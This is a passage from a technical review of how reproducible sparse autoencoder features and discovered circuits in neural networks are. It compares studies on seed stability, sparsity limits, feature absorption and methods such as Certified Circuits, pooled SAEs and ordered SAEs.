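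The paper also adapts a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries must contain the same features, apart from their order and scale. Both must reconstruct the data perfectly from at most k features at a time, and no two different combinations of k features may produce the same vector. The data must also include a particular set of k × C(d, k)² examples, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from d. With 16,384 features and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ examples. Real dictionaries may agree without meeting these conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

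Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026, *PHYSSAE*) found much lower scores when they trained L1 SAEs on small networks that solve physics equations. The average matched similarity across seeds was 0.33 to 0.37, and 1 to 2 per cent of features exceeded 0.7. Those SAEs had 512 features in 128 dimensions, where even a random direction's best match would have a similarity of about 0.27.

### How much training data do features need?

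An SAE can reconstruct activations accurately long before its features stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits active features across a whole batch of tokens.

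| Training tokens | Features shared with the reference (BatchTopK) | Features shared with the reference (L1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

At 25 million tokens, reconstruction quality was already very close to the reference, but the BatchTopK SAE shared only a sixth of its features with the reference. A dictionary that reconstructs well may therefore still change with more training.

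The study doesn't show how many features would match if both SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, because it has no second reference run. Some of the 71 per cent that didn't match at 50 million might never match. The runs also seem to have started from the same weights. In two of the paper's three example pairs, the matching features have the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely otherwise. If the runs did share starting weights, runs from different seeds would probably agree even less. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar concern about earlier work that matched features across layers in Google's Gemma Scope SAEs, which all started from the same seed.

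Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the dataset grows, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that the best dictionary is unique except for the order of its features. The first assumption fails if training stops at a local minimum, and the second fails if directions within a subspace are interchangeable. Either failure could explain why the share of unstable features measured by Gerasimov and colleagues stopped falling.

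### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether one SAE is enough to predict which of its features will reappear. They trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and called a feature stable if it had a match in both other SAEs and unstable if it had a match in neither. They left out features with a match in only one and features that were almost never active.

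Their classifier used six simple statistics, such as how often a feature is active and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. Given a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, it ranked the stable one higher 87 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. Activation frequency alone achieved 61 per cent. The best single statistic, at 82 per cent, was "neighbour crowding", a feature's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

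Features in crowded regions were more likely to reappear. The researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run must find an isolated direction, while a crowded region leaves room for rotation. These matches are unlikely to be accidental pairings with unrelated neighbours. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-best candidates had correlations close to zero.

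Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that recurring subspaces don't explain their crowding result, since the matches are specific features and not arbitrary directions in the right region. However, the two results are compatible, because Lim and colleagues checked only stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues' account is mainly about unstable ones, which could be isolated from each other and still share a subspace of several hundred dimensions.

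The classifier also worked on larger Pythia models, where it did almost as well as classifiers trained on those models' own features. On GPT-2 small, it scored 77 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for one trained on GPT-2's features, after the six statistics were rescaled to GPT-2's typical values. Without rescaling, it scored 41 per cent, worse than guessing.

Lim and colleagues point out that they trained all their SAEs on the same data in the same order, which probably makes features easier to match. Paulo and Belrose did the same in their main experiments, as did Gerasimov and colleagues. The reappearance figures from these three studies therefore reflect only the effect of changing the starting weights, and two research groups that each collected their own text could well find less agreement.

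## How do the sparsity level and correlated features change what a dictionary learns?

The Lasso selects from a fixed list of variables, but an SAE also has to learn the list, which gives its training loss many local minima. Finding the sparse activations z is a convex problem when the dictionary D is a fixed set of directions of length 1. When D can change too, the problem is no longer convex, because the reconstruction multiplies D by z. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reproduce both of those vectors, and so can the same dictionary in reverse order. In a convex problem, the average of two best solutions is also a best solution. Here the average is two identical features pointing halfway between the vectors, and no combination of them can reproduce either vector.

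Two solutions that differ only in the order of their features are equivalent, but other local minima contain different features. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) shows that the L1 problem for N activation vectors has a convex form if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 features. For a million activation vectors, that is about 500 billion features.

### When is a sparse explanation unique?

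Even if two runs learned the same dictionary, they could represent a vector with different features. For example, if the dictionary contains the directions a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1) and c = (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1.6, 0.8) equals both a + c and 1.6a + 0.8b. Both representations are exact and use two features.

The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If an explanation uses fewer than half that many features, no other explanation is as sparse. The spark is 3 in the example, so one-feature explanations are guaranteed to be unique, but two-feature explanations are not.

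Calculating the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, because there are too many subsets to check. Mutual coherence, μ, is much easier to calculate. It is the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two directions. David Donoho and Michael Elad proved in 2003 that an explanation with k features is the sparsest possible, and unique, if

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

In the example, μ is 0.8 and the bound is 1.125, so the guarantee again covers only one active feature.

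Language-model dictionaries have far more directions than dimensions, which limits how low μ can be. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, μ is at least 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active features, while SAEs commonly use 32 to 150. Learned dictionaries have a much higher μ. Chaudhry and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 16 active features on Pythia-70M and found a maximum similarity of 0.986, at which the guarantee covers only one active feature.

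This bound is pessimistic. Random directions in 768 dimensions almost certainly have a spark of 769, which would make explanations with up to 384 features unique. But this uniqueness holds only for exact reconstruction, and SAEs reconstruct approximately. If two features have a similarity of 0.986, swapping one for the other changes the contribution by less than 3 per cent in squared length. The SAEs on Pythia-70M left 32 per cent of the variance unexplained, so such a swap could easily go unnoticed.

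### Three obstacles to identifiability

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) call an SAE identifiable if separate runs with unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and activations, apart from the order and sign of the features. They argue that three properties of standard SAEs prevent this.

Most SAEs allow only positive activations, so they need two opposite features to represent a quantity that can vary in both directions. This uses up capacity and creates pairs of features with an absolute similarity close to 1. Nelson and colleagues therefore use a version of TopK that keeps the k largest activations in absolute value, including negative ones.

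The dictionary may also be poorly conditioned, which means that features active together are too similar to separate reliably. The usual requirement is the restricted isometry property,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

for every sufficiently sparse z and a small δ. In other words, any small group of features should be nearly perpendicular. There are too many groups to check, so Nelson and colleagues require this only for features that are active on the same input or on a pair of observed inputs, and add a training penalty that encourages it. They prove that if this condition holds and features occur in varied enough combinations, two SAEs become identical as their reconstruction errors approach zero.

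The third obstacle is the encoder, which usually consists of one linear step and a cutoff. Finding the best sparse activations is a hard optimisation problem, and one step may not solve it even with the right dictionary. The researchers replaced this encoder with one that refines the activations in five steps.

They tested these changes cumulatively on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions and on activations from Pythia-160M. The table gives the average similarity of matched features across seeds, then the Jaccard index between the sets of features active on the same input.

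| SAE | Dictionary, synthetic | Active features, synthetic | Dictionary, Pythia | Active features, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Both signs allowed | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Conditioning penalty added | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data, SAEs that allowed both positive and negative activations learned very similar dictionaries but often activated different features. Applying a slower sparse-coding algorithm to the same dictionaries raised the overlap in active features from 0.49 to 0.91, so the encoder was the main cause of the mismatch. Allowing both signs helped a lot partly because the synthetic activations were also both positive and negative.

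On Pythia-160M, allowing both signs again made the SAEs more consistent, but the other two changes made them less consistent. The five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four and the least consistent features. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimisation is the remaining obstacle. Their theorem again gives little assurance of consistency, because the reconstruction errors were far from zero.

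### Too few active features

The number of features that may be active at once affects which dictionary gives the best reconstruction. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions and each has a strength of 1. Both are present in 40 per cent of inputs, A alone in 10 per cent, B alone in 10 per cent, and neither in the remaining 40 per cent.

The correct dictionary contains A and B. If only one feature can be active at a time, this dictionary misses one concept whenever both are present, and its average squared error is 0.40. Replacing B with an equal mixture of A and B lowers the error to 0.05, because the mixture reproduces the joint inputs perfectly and captures half of B when B occurs alone. If two features can be active, the correct dictionary has no error, while the dictionary with the mixture still has an error of 0.05.

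*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) found the same effect in trained SAEs. In its smallest experiment, the data had five perpendicular features, with two active on average, and one feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an average of two active features learned all five correctly. They then started an SAE at the correct dictionary but allowed only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, and each of the four features gained a component of the fifth. When they made the correlations negative, the added components became negative too.

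They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum when the number of active features is too low, so more training data or a better starting point would not help.

In a larger experiment with 50 features and 11 active on average, an SAE limited to five active features had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. Researchers often compare SAEs by reconstruction error at a given sparsity, and by that measure they would reject the correct dictionary here. In the SAE with five active features, every feature was mixed. The SAE with 18 active features also contained mixtures, but many of its features were correct. Starting with too many active features and lowering the number during training recovered the right features, whereas starting with too few and raising the number did not fully repair them.

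Nobody knows the correct number of active features per input for a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of directions in the dictionary. This average rises when many features contain pieces of the same other features, because that makes them more alike. In the experiment with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true value of 11 active features.

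They then trained SAEs with 32,768 features on layer 5 of Gemma-2-2B. The average similarity rose sharply when they allowed fewer than about 200 active features. Performance on more than 100 probing tasks, in which a simple classifier predicts a labelled concept from a few features, peaked near 200. SAEs for Llama-3.2-1B showed a similar pattern. Many published SAEs have fewer than 100 active features, which would be too few by this measure.

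The evidence rules out low numbers of active features more clearly than it identifies the right number. On Gemma, the similarity curve was nearly flat over a wide range above 200. In layer 12, some features seemed cleaner in an SAE with 750 active features than in one with 200, while others seemed more mixed, so there may be no single number that suits every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend using the similarity measure alongside others, such as probing.

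### Splitting and absorption

Dictionary size also matters because of feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary splits into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a Gemma-2-2B dictionary with one feature for tokens that start with a lowercase L and another for tokens that start with an uppercase L. They don't consider this a serious problem, because both features are easy to find.

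Feature absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma-2-2B dictionary, one feature seemed to detect tokens that start with S, but on the token "short" a narrower feature had absorbed it. The broader feature was inactive there, and a feature specific to "short" was active instead. The narrower feature's direction included a component for "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues removed the whole narrower feature, the model's preference for S as the first letter fell greatly, but removing the feature without that component had no significant effect.

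Absorption lowers the sparsity penalty. If "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular and both have a strength of 1, two separate features incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points halfway between them reproduces the same vector with an activation of 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. If the number of active features is limited instead, merging the two allows another feature to be active.

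Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure counts only cases where the main feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes over, so it probably misses some absorption. They warn that absorption makes features unreliable as detectors of behaviours such as deception, because a feature may seem to work on most examples but be inactive on others for no obvious reason.

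Dorrell proves a more general result for the L1 penalty. An optimal dictionary can't contain a "labrador" feature that is active only when a "dog" feature is active, unless the two have the same direction. Dorrell found no pair that broke the corresponding condition among 3,700 frequently active features in an SAE for GPT-2 small. An SAE's lack of such a hierarchy is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks one.

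### Does any dictionary size give the right features?

If SAEs found a model's basic units, a large enough dictionary would contain all of them, and none could be broken down further. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) tested both predictions.

One experiment compared SAEs of different sizes by moving features from a larger one into a smaller one. Adding a feature usually improved the reconstruction if its cosine similarity with every feature in the smaller GPT-2 dictionary was below 0.7, so small dictionaries were incomplete. More similar features usually made the reconstruction worse, because they represented the same information twice. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these responded to "make sure", and the smaller SAE's reconstruction was noticeably worse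 on inputs where that feature was active.

To test whether the features of large dictionaries can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. The second SAE represented each direction as a combination of about four more general ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. For example, the combination for the "Einstein" feature included science, famous people, German and words starting with E. Given descriptions of the general directions, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

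The sparsity penalty can produce such combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary might learn six features and use two for a blue square, while a larger one could learn all nine combinations and use only one for it. However, the second SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may also have a component of its own. The second SAE is subject to the same distortions as the first.

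Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that basic features exist and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained TopK SAEs on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70 per cent of the features in 4,096-feature dictionaries had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. In these two models, 26 to 59 per cent of features matched between dictionaries trained on different collections of text.

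These results are compatible with Leask and colleagues' finding that small dictionaries are incomplete, because a small dictionary can omit many features and still find some that persist in larger ones. Leask and colleagues counted features of a larger dictionary that were missing from a smaller one, while Peng and colleagues counted features of a smaller dictionary that survived in larger ones.

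Researchers disagree most about splitting, in which a broad feature breaks into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Peng and colleagues found that the broad feature can return when the dictionary grows further. In a dictionary of 512 features, a feature for words starting with "a" detected 96 per cent of words starting with "ab". Its counterpart detected only 24 per cent in a dictionary of 2,048, but 95 per cent in one of 131,072. The dip disappeared when the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too tight a sparsity limit caused the splitting.

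Dorrell reaches the opposite conclusion for the L1 penalty, which encourages features to split until every distinct direction in the data has its own. This may be because merging two features always lowers an L1 penalty, but may bring no benefit under a generous limit on active features. Peng and colleagues tested only two embedding models, so it is still unknown whether broad features return in the residual streams that most interpretability researchers study.

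### Buying stability with bias

Gerasimov and colleagues compared several types of SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2, all with 16,384 features. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. As before, unstable features reappear under at most 5 per cent of other seeds, and stable ones under at least 95 per cent.

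| SAE | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

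The L1 dictionaries are by far the most reproducible, but they explain less variance than TopK dictionaries with a similar number of active features. One likely reason is that the L1 penalty shrinks activations, which Chaudhry and colleagues found it did by up to about 25 per cent on Pythia-70M. Shrinking an otherwise perfect reconstruction by 25 per cent leaves 0.25², or about 6 per cent, of the variance unexplained. That is close to the difference in variance explained between L1 with 62 active features and TopK with 64.

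The L1 penalty causes this bias, but it also separates some representations that TopK ranks equally. In the earlier example with three directions, a + c has a total activation of 2 and 1.6a + 0.8b has a total of 2.4. The L1 penalty is lower for the first, while a limit of two active features allows both equally. This may partly explain why L1 dictionaries vary less between seeds.

The trade-off isn't strict. JumpReLU with 93 active features explained as much variance as TopK with 80, but had a third as many unstable features. The ranking also isn't universal, since Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1 on other models.

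Reproducibility also conflicts with the advice to allow more active features. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised the number of active features in TopK from 32 to 80, the share of stable features fell from 62 to 50 per cent. They did not test numbers as high as 200, and the right number for GPT-2 is unknown. But a dictionary with too few active features could be reproducible because every run learns the same mixtures of features, just as the Lasso reliably selected the false variable X₃.

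### The adaptive elastic net SAE

Chaudhry and colleagues try to reduce the bias of the L1 penalty without losing its other advantages. Large dictionaries can satisfy the irrepresentable condition, although the paper claims that they necessarily violate it. For 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions, the condition would hold for nearly all random sets of 32 active features, but for almost no sets of 64. But learned directions are more correlated than random ones, so violations are probably common in practice.

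For each activation vector x, their SAE minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ₁ Σⱼ wⱼ|zⱼ| + λ₂‖z‖².

The squared term comes from the elastic net and limits how sharply the best activations can change when the input changes slightly. The weights wⱼ come from the adaptive Lasso. Training keeps a running average of each feature's activation and gives features with higher averages a smaller penalty. Unlike the ordinary adaptive Lasso, which calculates its weights for one regression, this method applies the same weights to every input, so a rare but genuine feature could get a large penalty even on the inputs where it matters.

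The researchers tested the method on synthetic data with 1,024 directions whose expected similarity was 0.9. With about 16 features active at a time, 97.7 per cent of the features in a TopK SAE were dead (never active), compared with 40.9 per cent in the new SAE. That left about 24 working features in the TopK SAE and 605 in the new one, which also explained slightly more variance (0.51 against 0.47). But the researchers trained every SAE without the auxiliary loss that normally revives dead features in TopK, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference.

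On language models, the new SAE usually had fewer dead features than TopK but reconstructed less well. On Pythia-70M with about 32 active features, 1.3 per cent of its features were dead and it explained 0.72 of the variance, compared with 13.9 per cent and 0.76 for TopK. With about 16 active features, however, it had more dead features than TopK. On Llama 3.1 8B with about 32 active features, it explained 0.20 of the variance, compared with 0.51 for TopK.

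"Stability" in this work mostly refers to how much the activations change when the input changes, with the dictionary held fixed. The main experiments on Pythia-70M used three seeds, but they compare overall scores such as explained variance and don't match individual features between seeds. It is therefore still unclear whether the adaptive elastic net makes features more likely to reappear under another seed. Even the overall scores were less consistent for the new SAE than for TopK. With about 32 active features, the new SAE's explained variance ranged from 0.696 to 0.759, while TopK's stayed between 0.759 and 0.760.

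## Which procedures make circuits and dictionaries more reproducible?

Researchers can make circuits and dictionaries more reproducible by repeating the analysis under varied conditions and keeping what recurs, or by restricting the training so that fewer solutions are possible. Restrictions need particular care because they can make runs agree without making any of them more accurate. Publishing the seed, prompts and settings lets everyone who reruns the analysis get the same answer, but it is less useful because it hides the variation without reducing it.

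### Certified Circuits

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a vote to an existing discovery method. This works with any method that turns a set of examples into a circuit, whether the circuit's components are neurons or edges. The procedure has five steps.

1. Delete each example from the dataset independently with probability p.
2. Run the discovery method on the remaining examples and record which components it selects.
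3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times (1,000 in the paper) and count the votes for each component.
4. Certify a component "in" if its selection frequency is above a threshold τ, certify it "out" if the frequency is below 1 − τ, and otherwise abstain.
5. Build the circuit from the components certified in.

The votes only estimate the true selection frequency, so step 4 uses a statistical test that corrects for the number of components. The chance of wrongly certifying even one component is at most 0.1 per cent. With 32,491 edges and a threshold of 0.9, an edge needs about 95 per cent of the 1,000 votes to pass.

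The guarantee concerns edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. It covers up to

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

edits, where the brackets mean the whole part of the number. Anani and colleagues call r the certified radius.

The formula works because a rerun rarely includes an edited example. If someone edits r examples, step 1 deletes all of them with probability pʳ, and the discovery method then runs on the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore change a component's selection frequency by at most 1 − pʳ. A component whose frequency was above τ before the edits keeps its majority if τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least 0.5, and solving for r gives the radius.

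For example, if τ and p are both 0.9, log 0.6 / log 0.9 is 4.85, so the radius is 4. Four edits can lower a frequency of 0.9 by at most 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, to 0.556, which is still a majority. Five edits could lower it to 0.49.

Anani and colleagues prove that after any r edits to the dataset, every component certified as part of the circuit would still win a simple majority. This is weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays the same. A component whose frequency falls to 0.556 keeps its majority but no longer passes the threshold of 0.9, so a rerun on the edited dataset would abstain and leave it out. With these settings, even one edit could lower a unanimous vote to 0.9, which is not above the threshold. These are worst cases, and most edits should have a much smaller effect.

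The radius depends only on τ and p, so deleting more examples increases it. For GPT-2 small, the researchers used 100 prompts and deletion probabilities of up to 0.99, which gives a radius of 50 at a threshold of 0.9. At 0.99, each rerun keeps one prompt on average. About 37 per cent of reruns would keep none, so the procedure must handle empty samples specially, or no edge could receive 90 per cent of the votes. The certified circuit is then roughly the set of edges the method would select from almost any single prompt.

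### Accuracy and size of certified circuits

The main experiments used ResNet-101, an image classifier, with 50 photographs for each of 100 ImageNet classes. The components were the network's 3,840 feature channels, and the underlying method kept the channels with the highest relevance scores in each layer. With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion probability of 0.6, the radius was 1.

The researchers set all channels outside the circuit to zero and measured how often the network still recognised photographs of the circuit's class. They tried a range of circuit sizes. The table gives the highest accuracy and the share of channels in the circuit that achieved it.

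| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70% of channels) | 95% (34%) |
| Blurred (ImageNet-C) | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| Unusual contexts and poses (OOD-CV) | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| Chosen to fool classifiers (ImageNet-A) | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |

These accuracies don't show that the circuits are faithful. Every test photograph belongs to the circuit's own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every photograph "crocodile" would be 100 per cent accurate. This is probably why a circuit can recognise 94 per cent of the photographs in the last row when the full network recognises only 7 per cent. A certified circuit favours its class more strongly than the network does, which may or may not reflect how the network recognises the class.

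The gains from certification also depended on the model and on how channels were scored. With two other scoring methods, certification raised accuracy on the original photographs by only one or two percentage points. On ViT-B/16, an image transformer, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points.

The GPT-2 small experiments used EAP-IG as the underlying method and tested it on IOI, on a harder version of IOI and on a version of Greater-Than. Certified and uncertified circuits both reached 100 per cent accuracy on ordinary prompts, but the certified ones were smaller, with 13 per cent of the model's edges instead of 30 for IOI and 1 per cent instead of 4 for Greater-Than. When the prompts contained extra distracting text, certification raised accuracy from 85 to 91 per cent on the harder IOI task and made little difference on the other two. Some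 of that six-point gain could be luck, because the researchers reported the best of nine combinations of τ and p on a test of only 100 prompts.

### Overlap and cost

Anani and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure 40 times on the same ImageNet photographs, with new random deletions each time. The mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits was 0.973, which they present as stability across seeds. But the underlying method has no random step, so it would return an identical circuit every time from the same photographs. The result shows that with 1,000 reruns, the vote produces nearly the same circuit whichever deletions are drawn, but it isn't evidence that certified circuits vary less than ordinary ones.

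A better test was to search for each circuit again on the shifted photographs. The certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap with the originals than ordinary circuits. The exception was a collection of objects outside ImageNet's categories, where the overlap varied widely for both kinds of circuit. This comparison covered only image classifiers, so it is unclear how much certification would help with the unstable language-model circuits described earlier.

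The threshold seems to matter as well as the voting. When the researchers used the same 1,000 reruns but kept every channel with more than half the votes, the circuits were less accurate than the certified ones.

Certification can require little extra computation. On ResNet-101, it took 2.4 times as long as finding one ordinary circuit, because the researchers scored each photograph once and reused the scores in every rerun. EAP-IG also averages scores from separate prompts, so reusing scores should work there too. ACDC and learned masks need a new search for each set of prompts, so 1,000 reruns would take about 1,000 times as much computation as one search.

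### Certification and stability selection

Like stability selection, Certified Circuits reruns a method on random parts of the data and keeps what the method selects most often. But stability selection limits the expected number of false or rarely selected variables, while certification limits how much a few edits to the data can change how often the method selects a component.

The guarantees also cover different changes to the data. Certification requires no assumption about where the examples came from, but it holds only for a limited number of edits. Replacing all 100 prompts with new ones from the same template would count as 100 edits, twice the radius of 50. Shah and Samworth's bound does apply to fresh samples if the prompts are drawn independently, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular edge will be selected again.

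Neither guarantee covers changes to the metric, patching method or sparsity threshold, because every rerun keeps them fixed. In Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity*, such choices caused far more of the disagreement than the prompt sample did.

Certification also has the weaknesses of stability selection described earlier. It would certify an error that the method makes every time, such as selecting the false variable X₃, and abstain on interchangeable edges that split the vote.

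### Bootstrap edge selection

A simpler form of resampling appeared in a 2025 competition on finding circuits, run by the BlackboxNLP workshop on interpreting language models. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) found that an edge's EAP-IG score can change sign between samples of prompts. The sign shows whether the edge helps with the task (positive) or hurts (negative). For IOI in GPT-2 small, 9.1 per cent of edges had scores that were positive in some of ten samples and negative in others.

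Their filter scores each edge on ten bootstrap datasets and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ten scores. It keeps the edge if the interval

μ ± 1.96 σ/√10

lies entirely on one side of a chosen cutoff. Then the circuit is built from the remaining edges, using μ as the score.

This test is more lenient than it looks. The standard deviation σ already measures how much an edge's score varies between datasets. Dividing it by √10 gives the uncertainty in μ. That uncertainty shrinks as bootstrap datasets are added, so almost any edge would eventually pass. With ten datasets and a cutoff close to zero, an edge can pass when μ is only 0.62σ from zero. If the scores are normally distributed, such an edge would have the opposite sign to μ in about 27 per cent of datasets.

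The competition measured faithfulness at nine circuit sizes and combined the results in two ways. The first measure improves when circuits do the task better, even if they outperform the full model. The second worsens with any difference from the full model. On validation data, Nikankin and colleagues found that the bootstrap filter alone improved the first measure in all six combinations of task and model they tried, but worsened the second in four. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, the difference from the full model rose from 0.025 to 0.285. Removing edges with negative or uncertain effects can therefore make a circuit better at the task but a less accurate description of the model.

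*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on the competition, suggests that removing inconsistent edges may act as regularisation. Another team averaged the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this raised the first measure from 1.85 for EAP-IG alone to 2.43 and left the second at 0.03. Averaging over methods is promising because it reduces the influence of any one estimate, whereas CEAP tries to make a single estimate more accurate. However, neither team reported how much its circuits overlapped across repeated searches, so both results concern performance rather than reproducibility.

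### Pooling features that recur

Voting can also work for dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs trained from different seeds and removed near-duplicates, using their usual cosine cutoff of 0.7. They calculated how often each remaining feature appeared in the source SAEs, then used the 16,384 most frequent ones as the starting dictionary for a new SAE, which they trained briefly on about 2 million tokens.

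The pooled SAE had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary SAE and explained nearly the same share of the variance. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to achieve this. Starting instead from the least frequent features produced a worse SAE than starting from random weights with the same brief training.

On other tests, the pooled SAE performed about as well as an ordinary TopK SAE. It scored 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary SAE, on how well a language model could explain its features, and its accuracy at predicting concepts from a single feature was 0.67, compared with 0.66. It scored slightly lower on two tests of whether removing a few features affects only the intended concept (0.26 compared with 0.27, and 0.09 compared with 0.11). Most of the compute goes to training the source SAEs, so a pool of ten takes about ten times as much compute as a single dictionary.

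Pooling improves stability without a new constraint, by choosing among features that ordinary training has already found. But Gerasimov and colleagues chose the features and measured their reappearance on the same set of runs, which somewhat inflates the result. The experiment also doesn't test whether two research groups would get the same features if each built a pool from its own runs. Every selected feature had a reappearance rate of at least about 0.3 before the brief training, but some fell below that afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions are useful for reconstruction.

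Pooling would also keep any mixture of concepts that a tight sparsity limit makes every run learn.

### Archetypal SAEs

An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) require each direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors. Using every vector would be impractical, so they group the vectors into 32,000 clusters and use weighted averages of the cluster centres instead. A relaxed version lets each direction move a small distance away from its average.

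In tests on image models, the average similarity between matched features from different runs on DINOv2 was 0.54 for TopK SAEs and 0.93 for the relaxed archetypal version. Explained variance was almost unchanged, at 89.3 per cent compared with 89.5 per cent. The relaxed archetypal version therefore seems much more stable, with almost no drawback beyond the clustering it requires.

However, *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the gain to shared initialisation and cites a companion study as evidence. Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode is consistent with this explanation. It starts each direction at a particular cluster centre, so two runs that use the same centres begin with the same dictionary whatever their seeds. They would then tend to learn similar features even if the constraint had no effect. A fair test of the constraint would start the directions from different centres in each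 run, or compute the clusters separately for each run.

Some evidence of better recovery doesn't rely on comparing runs. Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, such as gems, and tested whether a single feature could detect each object. Accuracy with DINOv2 was 94 per cent for the relaxed version and 81 per cent for TopK. The archetypal directions were also closer to the directions that image classifiers use to separate their classes. These gains suggest that the features are more accurate, though the improvement could come from starting at cluster centres rather than from the constraint.

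It is unclear whether any of this carries over to language models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs on text and could not get competitive reconstruction. *Aligned Training* proposes a different restriction, which keeps each feature's encoder and decoder vectors aligned, and reports higher similarity across seeds for two types of SAE.

### Ordered SAEs

*Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method meant to give features a fixed order. During training, the SAE often has to reconstruct its input from only the first few features in the dictionary, with the number chosen at random. This favours putting the most useful features first. The method extends Matryoshka SAEs, which do the same with a small number of nested groups.

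Wang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, including perfect reconstruction and a dictionary for which sparse explanations are unique, the best solution contains the true features in order of how often they occur. The usual measures match features regardless of their position, so any gain in matched similarity must come from changes in the features themselves, not from fixing their order.

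On artificial data with 100 known features, ordered SAEs were more similar across runs than ordinary TopK SAEs, with an average similarity of 0.66 compared with 0.57. This gain understates the improvement, because similarity to the true features rose much more, from 0.48 to 0.81. Reconstruction error also fell by about 70 per cent. The ordinary SAEs resembled each other more than they resembled the true features, which suggests that they shared some of their mistakes. But in a second experiment on artificial data, ordered SAEs were only about as consistent as the alternatives and had a higher reconstruction error.

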